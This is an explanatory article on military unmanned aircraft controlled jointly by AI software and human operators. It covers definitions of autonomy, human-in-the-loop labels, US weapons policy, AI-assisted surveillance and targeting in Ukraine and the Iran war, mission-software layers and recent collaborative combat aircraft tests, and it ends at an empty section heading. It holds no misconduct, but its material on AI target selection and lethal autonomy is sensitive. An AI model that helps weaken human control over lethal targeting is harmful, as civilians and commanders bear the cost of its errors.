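# Unmanned aircraft controlled jointly by AI and human operators: military surveillance, targeting and the cost of errors

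## What joint human and AI control of an unmanned aircraft means

An unmanned aircraft, or drone, has no one on board. A person may fly it by radio from the ground or from another aircraft, software may fly it, or the two may share the work. Armed forces use drones to watch places and people, to find targets and to attack them. In nearly all the drones they now use, people and software share the work. The operator, who commands or supervises the aircraft, gives orders, sets limits or approves attacks. Software keeps the aircraft level, follows a route, holds the camera on a road, marks vehicles in the video and sometimes steers a warhead over the last stretch of its flight.

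The division of work between software and operator varies between aircraft, and it can change within a second during a flight, for instance when the radio link fails. It is therefore usually more useful to ask which jobs the software does and how the operator can still intervene than to ask whether a drone "is autonomous".

### The parts of the system

The airframe is the body, wings or rotors, and engine. Its sensors usually include a daylight camera and an infrared camera, which registers heat. Larger aircraft often also carry radar and receivers for radio signals. The autopilot is a small computer that reads the aircraft's tilt, speed and position many times a second and holds a course and height by moving the control surfaces or changing the speed of the rotors. Mission software turns an order such as "patrol this area" into routes, manoeuvres and sensor use, and sends the resulting headings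 and heights to the autopilot.

The operator works at a station, which may be a cabin full of screens on another continent, a tablet in a trench or a display in a fighter's cockpit. A data link, either direct radio or a satellite relay, carries commands from the station to the aircraft and video back.

In *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande call the link between operator and aircraft the one critical weakness that today's unmanned systems share. Jamming, hills, distance or the curve of the Earth can cut the link, and most of these machines then crash or drift off course. Cheap drones are more likely to do so than large ones, which normally fly a stored route home when they lose contact. On both kinds, software that can do more on its own makes a broken link matter less to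 the mission, but it also leaves the operator less able to affect what happens next.

### Three kinds of aircraft

Large remotely piloted aircraft, such as the American MQ-9 Reaper, can fly for most of a day while filming the ground and carrying guided missiles or bombs. One crew member flies the aircraft and another works the sensors, often from thousands of kilometres away, while analysts elsewhere watch the same video.

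Collaborative combat aircraft (CCAs), an American name for what were earlier called "loyal wingmen", are semi-autonomous unmanned jets that fly with crewed fighters and take orders from their crews. A fighter pilot cannot steer a second jet by hand while flying the first, so the orders have to be broad (go there, search that sector) and the mission software has to work out the flying. The US Air Force has planned to spend more than $8.9 billion on CCAs in fiscal years 2025 to 2029. It wants the first batch mainly to carry extra missiles for crewed fighters, and a later batch to have more autonomy and take on jobs such as electronic warfare. The US Marine Corps picked Northrop Grumman and Kratos in January 2026 to develop its own CCA, and China paraded several broadly similar designs in September 2025.

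Small one-way attack drones carry a warhead and destroy themselves on the target. The most common type in Ukraine is the first-person-view drone, which a pilot steers using video from its nose camera. According to CSIS, a typical strike takes three to six people: a pilot for each drone, someone watching the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload and a commander who decides whether to attack. Software has begun to take over some of this work. Automatic target recognition and navigation assistance are already routine in Ukraine, and some drones have terminal guidance, in which software steers the drone over the last stretch to a target that a person has already selected.

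### Automation and autonomy

An automated system follows fixed rules. For example, an autopilot that holds 3,000 metres makes the same correction every time the aircraft sinks by the same amount. An autonomous system chooses an action based on the conditions it senses. If an aircraft is ordered to watch a road and cloud blocks its camera, mission software that works out a new circling path with a clear view of the road is autonomous for that task, because nobody specified the path beforehand.

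The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, drew a similar line between automation and autonomy. In the passage that C4ISRNET (2016) quoted from its study, autonomy results when someone delegates a decision to an entity authorised to act within specific boundaries, while a system whose rules permit no deviation is merely automated. *Greater Autonomy for Unmanned Military Systems Urged*, the Federation of American Scientists' summary of a report the board wrote four years earlier, instead describes autonomy as the automation of a particular function within programmed limits, with some level of human supervision.

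The two definitions do not quite fit together, and the border between them is also blurred in practice. A neural network that recognises trucks runs the same arithmetic on every image, which resembles following a fixed rule, but no engineer wrote that rule and no one can tell from it what the network will output for an unfamiliar scene. In both reports, the board kept the idea of a limit that people set in advance. The 2012 wording also treats autonomy as a property of a function rather than of a machine, which is a useful distinction for aircraft.

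### Four functions, automated to different degrees

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) developed that idea in a form that engineers and psychologists still use. It divides the work of a human-machine system into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and doing it. Designers can automate each function separately, to any degree from fully manual to fully automatic.

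The paper sets out a ten-step scale for decisions. At the bottom, the computer gives no help. Further up, it narrows the options, then suggests one, then carries out its suggestion if the person approves, then gives the person a limited time to veto the action before it proceeds. Above that, it acts first and reports afterwards, or reports only on request. At the top, it acts without regard to the person.

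Take a large surveillance aircraft with orders to watch ten kilometres of road for twelve hours and to report any truck that stops at a certain farm. The work might divide like this:

| Function | What it involves on this mission | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Keeping the road in view while the aircraft circles | Software, though the operator can take over the camera |
| Analysis | Picking out vehicles and following them; judging what a stopped truck is doing | Software for the first part, a human analyst for the second |
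| Decision | A truck leaves the farm: follow it, or stay with the road? | Software suggests, the operator chooses |
| Action | Flying the new path | Mission software and autopilot |

Automation is high for gathering information and for action, moderate for analysis, and low for the decision. If the data link drops just as the truck pulls out, and the operator's orders allow it, the software may follow the truck on its own. The decision then goes from low to full automation without any change to the aircraft.

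A weakness of the model is that the functions influence one another. If the software marks only some of the trucks on the road, the operator will mostly choose among those. The decision still counts as human on the scale, but the software's analysis has already determined much of it. The three researchers also recognized a related problem, that automation changes human work rather than simply removing it. An operator who no longer flies the aircraft now has to check the software that does.

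### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers usually describe the human's role with three labels. A human *in* the loop must approve each action. A human *on* the loop can watch the action and stop it. A human *out of* the loop has no part once the system has started. These labels correspond roughly to the approval step, the veto step and all the steps above that on the ten-step scale.

The term "loop" comes from control engineering. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, cite a diagram by Sheridan and co-workers as perhaps one of the earliest to show such a loop. A sensor feeds a controller, the controller drives a motor or other actuator, and the sensor detects the result. An extended circuit lets a person monitor or reprogram the system. Sheridan contrasted this arrangement, supervisory control, with direct teleoperation, in which the person steers. Under supervisory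 control, the person sets goals and steps in when needed, while the machine does the continuous work.

Wilson and colleagues think the phrase "human in the loop" has since become a way of making AI systems sound safe. Most AI decision systems, they argue, have no such control loop. The system produces a recommendation and someone acts on it, but an outsider cannot tell from the phrase what that person could see, when they could intervene or whether intervening would have had any effect. This criticism is aimed at AI decision systems in general and applies only partly to drones, because flying one does involve a control loop. It does apply to software that searches video and suggests possible targets.

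Their distinction between an information loop and a control loop applies well to unmanned aircraft. An operator watching live video from a drone that will attack unless someone stops it is in the information loop, but is in the control loop only if a stop command can reach the drone in time.

All three labels can apply to one aircraft on one flight. A CCA might choose its own turns without approval (out of the loop), search a sector while the fighter pilot loosely monitors the results (on the loop), and release a missile only when the pilot authorizes it (in the loop). Calling the whole aircraft "autonomous" or "human-controlled" would misdescribe at least one of these functions.

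Even specialists can describe autonomy inconsistently. CSIS states that no one has yet fielded true end-to-end autonomy on board a drone, but in the next sentence it describes Russia's V2U drone as fully autonomous, and it later says Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. These statements may be consistent, perhaps because "fully" covers some functions and not others, but the paper does not explain how.

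The word "team", common in writing about CCAs, has the same defect. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, sorted 53 papers on human-AI teams and found that the term covered five different arrangements. In one study they discuss, a person and a face-recognition system controlled entry to a building, while in another, two people and an AI took reconnaissance photographs from the air. A finding about trust or workload in the first may not hold in the second.

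### The targeting cycle

Attacks follow a sequence, called the targeting cycle or kill chain, in which a person or machine finds, identifies, tracks and attacks an object, then assesses the result. US doctrine for targets that appear at short notice has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. "Fix" means establishing what and where the object is, and "target" covers choosing a weapon and getting approval.

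Before that approval, an analyst or a piece of software nominates an object or person as a possible target. Nomination determines what the approving officer looks at but does not commit anyone to an attack.

The steps need not happen on one aircraft. A surveillance drone may find a vehicle, software on a distant server may identify and nominate it as a target, an officer may approve the attack, and a second drone may carry it out. Ukraine's battlefield software, Delta, combines drone video, commercial satellite images, acoustic sensor data and reports that civilians send through chatbots. In such a system, much of the AI attributed to the drone runs on other computers.

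### Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons

The most detailed official definitions come from a U.S. Department of Defense directive, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), and they distinguish weapons by one step of the cycle, the selection of targets. An autonomous weapon system, once someone has switched it on, can select and attack targets without further input from an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended to engage only individual targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected.

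Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the 2023 revision changed "human operator" to "operator." The change makes little difference, since the new text defines an operator as a person.

Under the U.S. Department of Defense's definition, a semi-autonomous weapon must leave the operator in control of the decision to select targets. Software may acquire, track and identify potential targets, cue them to the operator, rank the selected ones, time the shot and guide the weapon to the target. Nearly the whole targeting cycle can therefore be automatic. The definition also sets no minimum for how much checking a selection involves, so an operator who accepts a nomination after a few seconds has selected a target just as much as one who studies the video for an hour.

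A specific target group has to be a discrete one, such as a particular formation of tanks, not a general class or model. An order to attack the three tanks now parked by the bridge selects a target group, but an order to attack any tank of that model in the valley does not. A weapon that can carry out the second order without further input is autonomous.

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that the categories depend on the operator's role in choosing and attacking targets, not on how sophisticated the technology is. A jet that takes off, navigates, searches and lands by itself is therefore a semi-autonomous weapon if it fires only at targets its operator picks. A cheap propeller drone is an autonomous weapon if someone launches it by hand towards a wood with instructions to hit any armoured vehicle it finds there. The directive does not cover unarmed surveillance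 drones, however well their software picks out people.

The Congressional Research Service, which writes briefings for the US Congress, pairs semi-autonomous weapons with the term "in the loop", human-supervised weapons with "on the loop" and autonomous weapons with "out of the loop". This pairing is useful but slightly inaccurate, because the directive counts human-supervised weapons as a kind of autonomous weapon. An operator's ability to stop a weapon does not remove it from that category, though it can affect which approvals the weapon needs.

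US policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", not a human in the loop. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, reported that the phrase "human in the loop" did not appear in the policy. The Congressional Research Service (2026) explained that a person can meet the requirement by assessing the surroundings and deciding to deploy the weapon, which may then operate autonomously.

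These definitions may change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year. CSIS wants the definition to cover software that selects targets and directs other weapons, arguing that the lethal decision increasingly happens in that software rather than in the weapons themselves. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favours a more modest update.

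The American definition does not bind other countries, and states have not agreed on a common one, although they have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014. Two governments can therefore both say they do not use such weapons and mean different things.

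## Why armed forces use these aircraft to watch and to target

Armed forces can fly an unmanned aircraft by radio link alone. They add onboard software because they collect more video than people can watch, enemies jam the link, and they are short of trained operators and time. They also want far more aircraft than they could buy or staff if each one were expensive and needed its own crew.

### More video than people can watch

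In 2010 General James Cartwright, then vice chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, said he needed 19 analysts to process the video from one Predator, the Reaper's predecessor. He said he would need 2,000 with the next generation of sensors, some of which could cover an area the size of a city. The Washington Times (2010) reported that Cartwright described the job as staring at "Death TV" and thought it a waste of manpower. A contractor's engineer told the newspaper that computers would be able to sort the footage within three years.

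In 2017 the Pentagon set up Project Maven to apply AI to drone video. Its director, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, described analysts spending 80 percent of their time on mundane tasks connected with watching the video. According to Government Executive's *The Pentagon's New Algorithmic Warfare Cell Gets Its First Mission* (2017), about 60 percent of the footage was of no interest because the aircraft was still flying to or from the area it was meant to watch. An analyst who did see something usually typed it into a spreadsheet. BigDATAwire (2017) quoted Shanahan as saying that people looked at screens for 6 to 11 hours at a time. Allen (2017) wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that even a team working around the clock could get through only a fraction of one drone's data, and that nobody ever looked at most of the rest.

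Ukraine now has the same problem on a larger scale. In March 2026 it opened an archive of combat drone footage to allied governments and companies to help them build better autonomous weapons. Ritters (2026), in *Ukraine is now the world's AI war lab*, put the archive at more than two million hours, or about 228 years of continuous viewing, with over five terabytes added every day. The Ukrainian defence ministry uses software to rank live video streams, placing fighting and large troop movements at the top and empty fields at the bottom. In 2024, people still did most of the classifying and logging, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*.

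### A link that the enemy can jam

CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of Ukrainian drone strikes from around 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. Units then often needed only one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine.

These figures need some caution because they rest on interviews with Ukrainian officials and equipment makers, and a strike could count as a success if it landed within a "reasonable radius" of the target. CSIS also attributes part of the gain to software making up for unskilled pilots, so jamming does not explain all of it. GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia* reports a much higher starting point from a Ukrainian official, who said in 2024 that the hit rate of manually flown drones had fallen to 30 to 50 percent. From there the software would roughly double the hit rate rather than quadruple it, which is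 still a large gain because each drone is destroyed whether or not it hits.

In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a frontline pilot who goes by Mex described a strike at 20 kilometres on what looked like a Russian tank, and said his unit could not have hit it without the extra guidance. Terminal guidance spread through Ukraine's short-range attack drones in 2025 and its medium-range ones in 2026, according to the newsletter Trench Art.

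Russia has responded to Ukrainian jamming in much the same way. Ukraine has shot down an AI-equipped version of the Molniya, a cheap plywood strike drone. This version flies without an antenna or an operator. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026) called the shootdown the first confirmed interception of that version. Each side's jamming gives the other a reason to shift more of the operator's work to the drone itself.

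Large aircraft also depend on their links to operators. The United States lost at least 45 Reapers in its 2026 war with Iran. An official quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. military has lost roughly 25% of its Reaper drones* (2026) said an unspecified number of them crashed after the link failed. The official did not attribute these failures to jamming, and links fail for other reasons.

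### Too few trained people, and too little time

Russia's army heavily outnumbers Ukraine's, which has few soldiers to spare and little time to train them. CSIS found that autonomous features let a soldier learn to operate a drone in 30 minutes to a day, a skill that once took extensive flying practice. This helped only a little at first, because in 2024 Ukraine began buying just 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, while it built nearly two million drones of all kinds.

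The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys technology from commercial firms, wants a successor to the Reaper that lets one person control several aircraft at once, according to Military Times' *Pentagon to explore cheaper replacements for the MQ-9 Reaper* (2026). Without more autonomy, controlling several aircraft would probably overload the operator. *What, Why and When?* (Rickli, Mantellassi and Ladetto, 2024) lists relief from such overload among the main reasons armed forces want autonomy.

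Speed is another reason armed forces give. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, says AI has cut some processes from days or hours to as little as seconds. Katrina Manson, a reporter who has written a history of Project Maven, discussed that statement with Hendrix (2026) in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*. She cautioned that AI may not be the reason American forces hit a thousand targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war. Central Command's term "processes" is also vague, and could cover anything from recognising a launcher to filling in a form. The British Army's claim is more specific. Its Project Asgard cut a battlefield analysis for a corps, a formation of several divisions, from 72 hours to 60 minutes, according to Army Technology.

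The need for speed is clearest in air defence, where the target is a weapon in flight. Ukraine has tested an interceptor drone in combat against a Shahed, a long-range Russian attack drone, and its defence minister said software had handled 95 percent of the engagement from launch to destruction. That figure is hard to interpret without a list of the steps it covers. According to Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator*, the operator apparently clicked only once.

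### Keeping people out of danger

Two American F-15 fighters went down over Iran in early April 2026. President Donald Trump said the operation to rescue one airman involved 68 fighters, 48 tankers, 13 rescue aircraft and four bombers, and the United States lost two special operations transports worth over $100 million each. Houston Cantwell, a retired Air Force brigadier general who once oversaw a unit of drone pilots, said in Task & Purpose's *The Iran war took a toll on the Air Force’s Reaper fleet* that he would much rather have "robot planes get shot down" than send a hundred aircraft after one pilot.

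Ukraine has a broader aim. Its military and industry officials told CSIS that they want to remove soldiers from direct combat altogether, and CSIS calls this an existential necessity given the size of the Russian army. In December 2024, near the village of Lyptsi, Ukrainian forces attacked without infantry, using dozens of armed ground robots and first-person-view drones. People steered all the machines by remote control, so the attack supports the case for unmanned vehicles in general more than for AI.

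### Cheaper aircraft in larger numbers

A Reaper costs $30 million to $50 million, depending on its sensors and weapons, and the United States has lost 45 of them, roughly a quarter of its fleet. Reapers fly slowly and often low, which makes them fairly easy to shoot down. The Defense Innovation Unit concluded that relying on small numbers of such aircraft is "unsustainable" against layered air defences. According to Breaking Defense's *DIU seeks cheaper drones to carry out Reaper missions* (2026), the unit wants drones designed with the expectation that some will be lost. This is partly to make the enemy fire expensive missiles at them faster than it can replace the missiles.

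The US Air Force applies similar reasoning to fighters with its Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCAs). It plans to have 500 combat-ready CCAs by 2032 and 1,000 in all, ExecutiveGov reports. The first two models are General Atomics' FQ-42A Vengeance and Anduril's FQ-44A Fury. Air Force Secretary Troy Meink expects CCAs to take over many of the missions that crewed fighters now fly, according to AVweb's *Air Force Plans 500 Autonomous Fighters By 2032*.

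A separate figure of 1,000, from MeriTalk's *Air Force Plans to Field 1,000 Autonomous Aircraft by 2032*, combines the 500 CCAs with 500 Massed Modular Aircraft, the planned successors to the Reaper. Meink expects a Massed Modular Aircraft to cost about half as much as a CCA and a tenth as much as a modern stealth fighter, which would put a CCA at about a fifth of the fighter's price.

The dates look ambitious. In July 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit aimed for 20 mission-ready Massed Modular Aircraft in fiscal year 2031, but by September Meink had promised the first 100 in 2029. The Air Force has asked Congress for $996.5 million in fiscal 2027 to begin buying CCAs and $1.37 billion to develop them further, figures that also appear in Military Times' *Vengeance and Fury* (2026). Congress had not approved the request when Meink spoke.

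### Why watching and targeting came first

Surveillance and targeting both begin with a search through images. An analyst counting trucks on a road and an officer looking for a missile launcher to attack need software for nearly the same task, which is to find a small object in a very large number of frames, label it and mark its position. Armed forces already had footage to train such software, but people had to label it first. Project Maven started with more than 150,000 hand-labelled images.

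Safety was another reason to start with video. Experts from industry and universities had advised the Pentagon to begin with a narrow, data-heavy problem where no lives were at stake and occasional failures would not be disastrous. Counting cars in video seemed to meet those conditions. Allen considered Maven a remarkable success, but he warned that the same footage can help determine whether a person is taking a direct part in hostilities, and therefore whether attacking that person is lawful.

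Armed forces can move easily from watching to targeting because the same aircraft often carries both a camera and a weapon, as the Reaper does. A Ukrainian workshop can also turn a small scouting drone into a bomber by changing what it carries. Intelligence and operations moved closer together as well. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran Maven day to day, wanted to deliver AI directly to the people conducting operations instead of passing it through intelligence staffs. According to Manson, the resulting platform, Maven Smart System, is now used in every US combatant command and supported the strikes on Iran. The original premise that failures would do little harm does not fit that use.

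### Civilians, restraint and doubt

Supporters also argue on humanitarian grounds that if software identifies targets better, fewer attacks will hit the wrong people. Army Technology asserts that AI in targeting leads to fewer unplanned casualties, but offers no evidence. Manson's account gives the idea a better basis. Many of Maven's backers had served in Iraq and Afghanistan, where American forces had enormous firepower but could not always direct it at the right place. A long-endurance aircraft like the Reaper may also help, because its crew is in no danger and can wait and look again.

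How much this helps civilians depends on what the software identifies. CSIS reports that automatic recognition now works at about one kilometre in combat, up from 300 metres, and can see through some decoys and camouflage. This evidence concerns military equipment, and software that reliably tells a tank from a tractor may be of no use in telling fighters from civilians.

Critics worry that militaries will use force more often if it is cheap and low-risk. Hendrix asked Manson what happens once the friction around lethal force has gone. Cantwell, who is on the other side of the argument, illustrated the concern when he said "We can't do that every day" about the great rescue operation, but said to send in the Reapers "every day, twice on Sunday".

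One reply is that risk to pilots restrains governments less than the critics suppose. The United States went to war with Iran using crewed fighters as well as drones, and the defense secretary estimated that the war would cost $37.5 billion by the end of September, so cheap aircraft cannot have been the deciding factor. This reply is stronger against the concern about starting a war than against concerns about how many strikes follow, or about small strikes in places where a captured pilot would be a political disaster.

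Another reply is that unmanned aircraft can also make escalation less likely. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, Trump called off a retaliatory strike and wrote that the expected deaths were not proportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. Manson reports that advocates of military AI go further and claim it will help deter wars. That claim is hard to test because there is no record of the wars that were deterred. The objection is weakest in the case of Ukraine, which did not choose its war.

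The objection to faster targeting is that people need time to question a target. A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds, though many people work in parallel and planners usually prepare the first day's list well in advance. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that, after a missile hit a school in Minab, Iran, and killed at least 168 people, a Ukrainian drone developer saw the strike as an example of a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. The weapon was a Tomahawk cruise missile, not a drone.

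Faster analysis could in principle leave more time for checking. A staff that finishes in one hour what used to take 72 has almost three days for a second look. The commander decides whether to use that time for checking, and an enemy with similar software will push the commander to spend it on more targets instead. Pentagon officials told Manson to expect wars fought faster than humans can think. Rickli and colleagues are somewhat more reassuring. They argue that armed forces have little incentive to field weapons whose behaviour they cannot predict, though an army whose manually flown drones mostly miss probably has more incentive to do so.

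A press article reposted on The Lowdown Blog (2026) reports that Ukrainian developers and leaders say they know the risks of these systems, while the drone maker SkyFall quietly tests software that can single out people. Human rights groups quoted in the article say that reducing life-or-death decisions to a calculation threatens humanity. Officials told CSIS that people would still decide whether to attack, even as software takes over the steps before that decision. Valerii Zaluzhnyi, Ukraine's former commander-in-chief, has warned that autonomous weapons will make the battlefield "totally ruthless". In Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia*, he gives that as a reason for Ukraine to master them quickly.

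## How an operator's order becomes the aircraft's flight

The plans for larger fleets all depend on software that can turn one short order into hours of flying. Suppose an operator has three small surveillance aircraft and wants to watch a bridge, a farm and a ridge until dark. The operator outlines the three areas on a map, sets a finishing time and presses a button. The order passes through several layers of software before any control surface on a wing moves. Designers name and divide these layers differently, and some merge two of them, but the software does much the same jobs.

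| Layer | What it receives | What it decides | What it reports back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator interface | Three areas, a finishing time, any limits such as a minimum height | Whether the order is complete, and how to express it in standard messages | The proposed plan, then each aircraft's position and progress |
| Task allocation | The areas, plus each aircraft's position, fuel and condition | Which aircraft goes to which area | The assignment, and any area it cannot cover |
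| Route planning | One aircraft's area, the terrain, the wind, no-fly zones | The path to the area and the circuit to fly over it | Arrival time and fuel left, or the lack of a safe route |
| Collision avoidance | The planned path and the positions of nearby aircraft and high ground | Whether the next stretch is clear and, if not, which way to turn | Any change it has made to the path |
| Autopilot | A heading, height and speed | How far to move each control surface and how much power to use | The heading, height and speed actually reached, and any fault |

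An order becomes more detailed as it passes down through the control system. "Watch the bridge" becomes an area on a map, then a circuit at a certain height, then a heading, and finally a few degrees of movement in a control surface. The system also summarizes the reports it sends back up. The autopilot produces a stream of readings every second, while the operator may see only a green symbol over the bridge. Nobody could manage several aircraft without these summaries, but they also hide some of what each aircraft does. If the route planner takes an aircraft the long way round a storm, the operator might notice only a later arrival time.

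Collision avoidance routinely overrides the layer above it. When two of the aircraft are about to collide, it turns one off its planned route without human approval, because the collision could happen before an operator could read and answer a warning. Once the path is clear, the aircraft returns to its route.

The operator interface varies most from one system to another. Autonodyne's *Autonomy Behaviors* describes control software for unmanned vehicles in which operators fill a task list from a menu of named behaviours. The screen uses the same names to show what each vehicle is doing. In a fighter, the interface can be a tablet, like the one an F-22 pilot used in November 2025 to control an MQ-20 Avenger, an older unmanned jet, according to The Aviationist's *YFQ-44A CCA Tests Shield AI’s Hivemind and Anduril’s Lattice AIs* (2026). The order then has to become a message that another company's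 aircraft can read. The US military has a standard set of such messages for mission-level commands between machines, the Universal Command and Control Interface, which the Open Architecture Management Office's *OAM Brochure* describes.

### Which aircraft goes where

Task allocation is easiest to follow with numbers. These are invented flight times, in minutes, from each aircraft to each area:

| | Bridge | Farm | Ridge |
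|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft 1 | 4 | 6 | 12 |
| Aircraft 2 | 5 | 14 | 10 |
| Aircraft 3 | 9 | 11 | 8 |

The best of the six ways to match three aircraft with three areas sends aircraft 1 to the farm (6 minutes), aircraft 2 to the bridge (5) and aircraft 3 to the ridge (8), for a total of 19 minutes. A person in a hurry might match the closest pair first and send aircraft 1 to the bridge (4). Aircraft 3 then takes the ridge (8), which leaves aircraft 2 with the farm (14), for a total of 26. Sending aircraft 1 to the farm instead adds two minutes to its trip but cuts nine from aircraft 2's.

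A person can check six combinations by hand, but ten aircraft and ten areas give more than 3.6 million. Software therefore uses a procedure such as the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the lowest total without listing every combination.

If aircraft 2 develops an engine fault just before launch, two aircraft remain for three areas. If the software again looks for the lowest total, it sends aircraft 1 to the bridge (4) and aircraft 3 to the ridge (8). The total drops to 12 minutes, but no aircraft watches the farm. The software leaves out the farm because that gives the smallest total, regardless of how much the farm matters. If the operator had marked the farm as essential, the best plan would send aircraft 1 there (6) and aircraft 3 to the ridge (8), for a total of 14 minutes, and leave the bridge unwatched.

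Aircraft 1 could also divide its time between the bridge and the farm. If they are ten minutes apart and it spends ten minutes over each, each goes unwatched for 30 minutes in every 40. The operator ordered all three areas watched but did not specify whether such gaps would be acceptable. A good interface would let the operator choose, but somebody has to design it to do so. Otherwise, the aircraft follow whatever priorities the programmer assumed the operator would have when choosing to minimise total flight time.

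If an aircraft drops out later in the flight, the software needs a new table based on where the others are now. The American company Shield AI tested this sort of replanning in Oklahoma in 2026 with its mission software, Hivemind. Hivemind flew a V-BAT drone, which relayed radio messages, in formation with several Hornet attack drones and adjusted to changes in the mission, according to Defence Blog's *Shield AI tests autonomous swarm teaming in Oklahoma*. RBC-Ukraine's *ШІ вперше керував бойовими дронами у системі рою* adds that the software changed routes and reassigned work among the drones in flight without human intervention. Both articles rely on the company's account.

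### A common interface for mission software

When one company writes all of an aircraft's software, a customer who wants a better route planner has to get it from that company. The US Air Force is trying to avoid this with its CCAs through the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), a published standard for the connection between mission software and the aircraft.

In the U.S. Air Force's slides *Air Dominance Architectures* (2025), the aircraft's manufacturer provides "flight autonomy", which performs the primary flight functions, and a software company provides "mission autonomy", which handles tactics and the mission. In the three-aircraft example, the manufacturer would provide the autopilot and the software company would provide task allocation. A-GRA also comes with reference code and a development kit for companies that want to write mission software, according to Mobility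 Engineering Technology's *Air Force Validates Software Architecture for Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program*.

A flight in February 2026 directly tested the idea. Anduril's YFQ-44A, the prototype of its Fury, took off and flew itself to a designated point, where Hivemind took over and completed a series of test tasks. The aircraft then switched to Anduril's own mission software, Lattice, repeated the tasks and landed. In the laboratory, the standard has cut the time needed to swap operator interfaces from four months to under five hours, according to an Air Force colonel cited in *Collaborative Combat Aircraft autonomy architecture, air vehicle being developed separately, official says* (Taylor, 2025).

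Open Arsenal's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)*, the Air Force's page promoting the standard, goes further and claims that mission software can move between aircraft in hours rather than months. That is probably true only after engineers have done the groundwork. Anduril's Jason Levin told The Aviationist that his company worked closely with Shield AI for several months before Hivemind flew on the Fury, and he called the integration a "significant technical endeavor".

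The split also protects basic safety. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force accelerates warfighter tech, releases foundational open architectures*, programmes can update mission software without affecting airworthiness because the safety-critical systems are separate. A bad update to the mission software should therefore not make the jet crash, but it could still send it to the wrong place.

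Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen, whose unit develops tactics for CCAs, described mission software as "essentially the pilot in the seat" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCA’s AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight*. Like a pilot, the software can move from one aircraft to another, but a new version can change how every aircraft in the fleet behaves at once. Shield AI expects that the Air Force will eventually fly a sortie, update the software overnight and fly again the next day, according to UA.News' *US Air Force semi-autonomous drones fly in formation for the first time*. An operator may then find that the aircraft carries out a patrol order differently than it did the day before.

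### What flew and what was simulated

Nearly all public information about the recent flights comes from the armed forces and companies that ran them. The aircraft were all real, but the combat was simulated, and in one case there was no combat.

On 11 December 2025 the US Navy flew two BQM-177As, unmanned jets normally used as practice targets, over the Point Mugu Sea Range in California under Hivemind's control. A virtual F/A-18 fighter led the mission and ordered the drones to defend patrol areas. When two simulated enemy aircraft tried to enter those areas, the real drones manoeuvred in response. NAVAIR's *Navy demonstrates AI-enabled autonomy for future collaborative combat aircraft* (2026) does not specify whether a person flew the virtual fighter. A Navy team leader described the flight as the first of a "fully autonomous aircraft" on a mission beyond the remote operator's sight, although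 the drones were following the lead fighter's orders throughout.

In February 2026, General Atomics flew its YFQ-42A with Sidekick, mission software from Collins Aerospace. An operator on the ground switched on the autonomy mode from a console and sent mission-level commands to the aircraft, which flew for more than four hours, according to Taylor in *Semi-autonomous Collaborative Combat Aircraft flight conducted using mission autonomy software*. The flight tested how the aircraft turned commands into manoeuvres, with no reported combat, real or simulated.

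In July 2026, a YFQ-44A fired a real AIM-120 air-to-air missile at a virtual target over the Mojave Desert. Engineers had first flown the aircraft with inert weapons and then checked in simulation that it carried out operator commands precisely, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*. The Air Force says a human operator decides whether to release any weapon, while the aircraft can carry out the firing sequence by itself within parameters the pilot sets.

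Stassis (2026) reports in *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* that, in the October 2026 test, an F-22 pilot directed a single YFQ-44A from the fighter's cockpit, acting as what the Air Force called a "quarterback". The drone's software turned the pilot's high-level directives into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. The Air Force disclosed neither the manoeuvres nor the tasks, according to Airforce Technology's *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*, so the achievement is hard to judge. "Fly to this point" and "keep enemy aircraft out of this area" could both count as high-level directives, but the second leaves much more work to the software.

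Shield AI later said that Hivemind had carried out the F-22 pilot's directives. Defense Daily's *Hivemind Enabled Drone Teaming for USAF CCA Last Month, Shield AI Says* reports that the company announced a second test at the same time. In that test, on 26 October, several CCAs flew in formation under Hivemind and practised tactics against aircraft beyond visual range. This is harder than following one pilot's orders because the aircraft also had to coordinate and avoid one another. The company did not state the number or models of the aircraft. UA.News describes no human role in the flight. It also mentions no real opponent, so the air combat was presumably simulated.

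### Adjustable autonomy and handover

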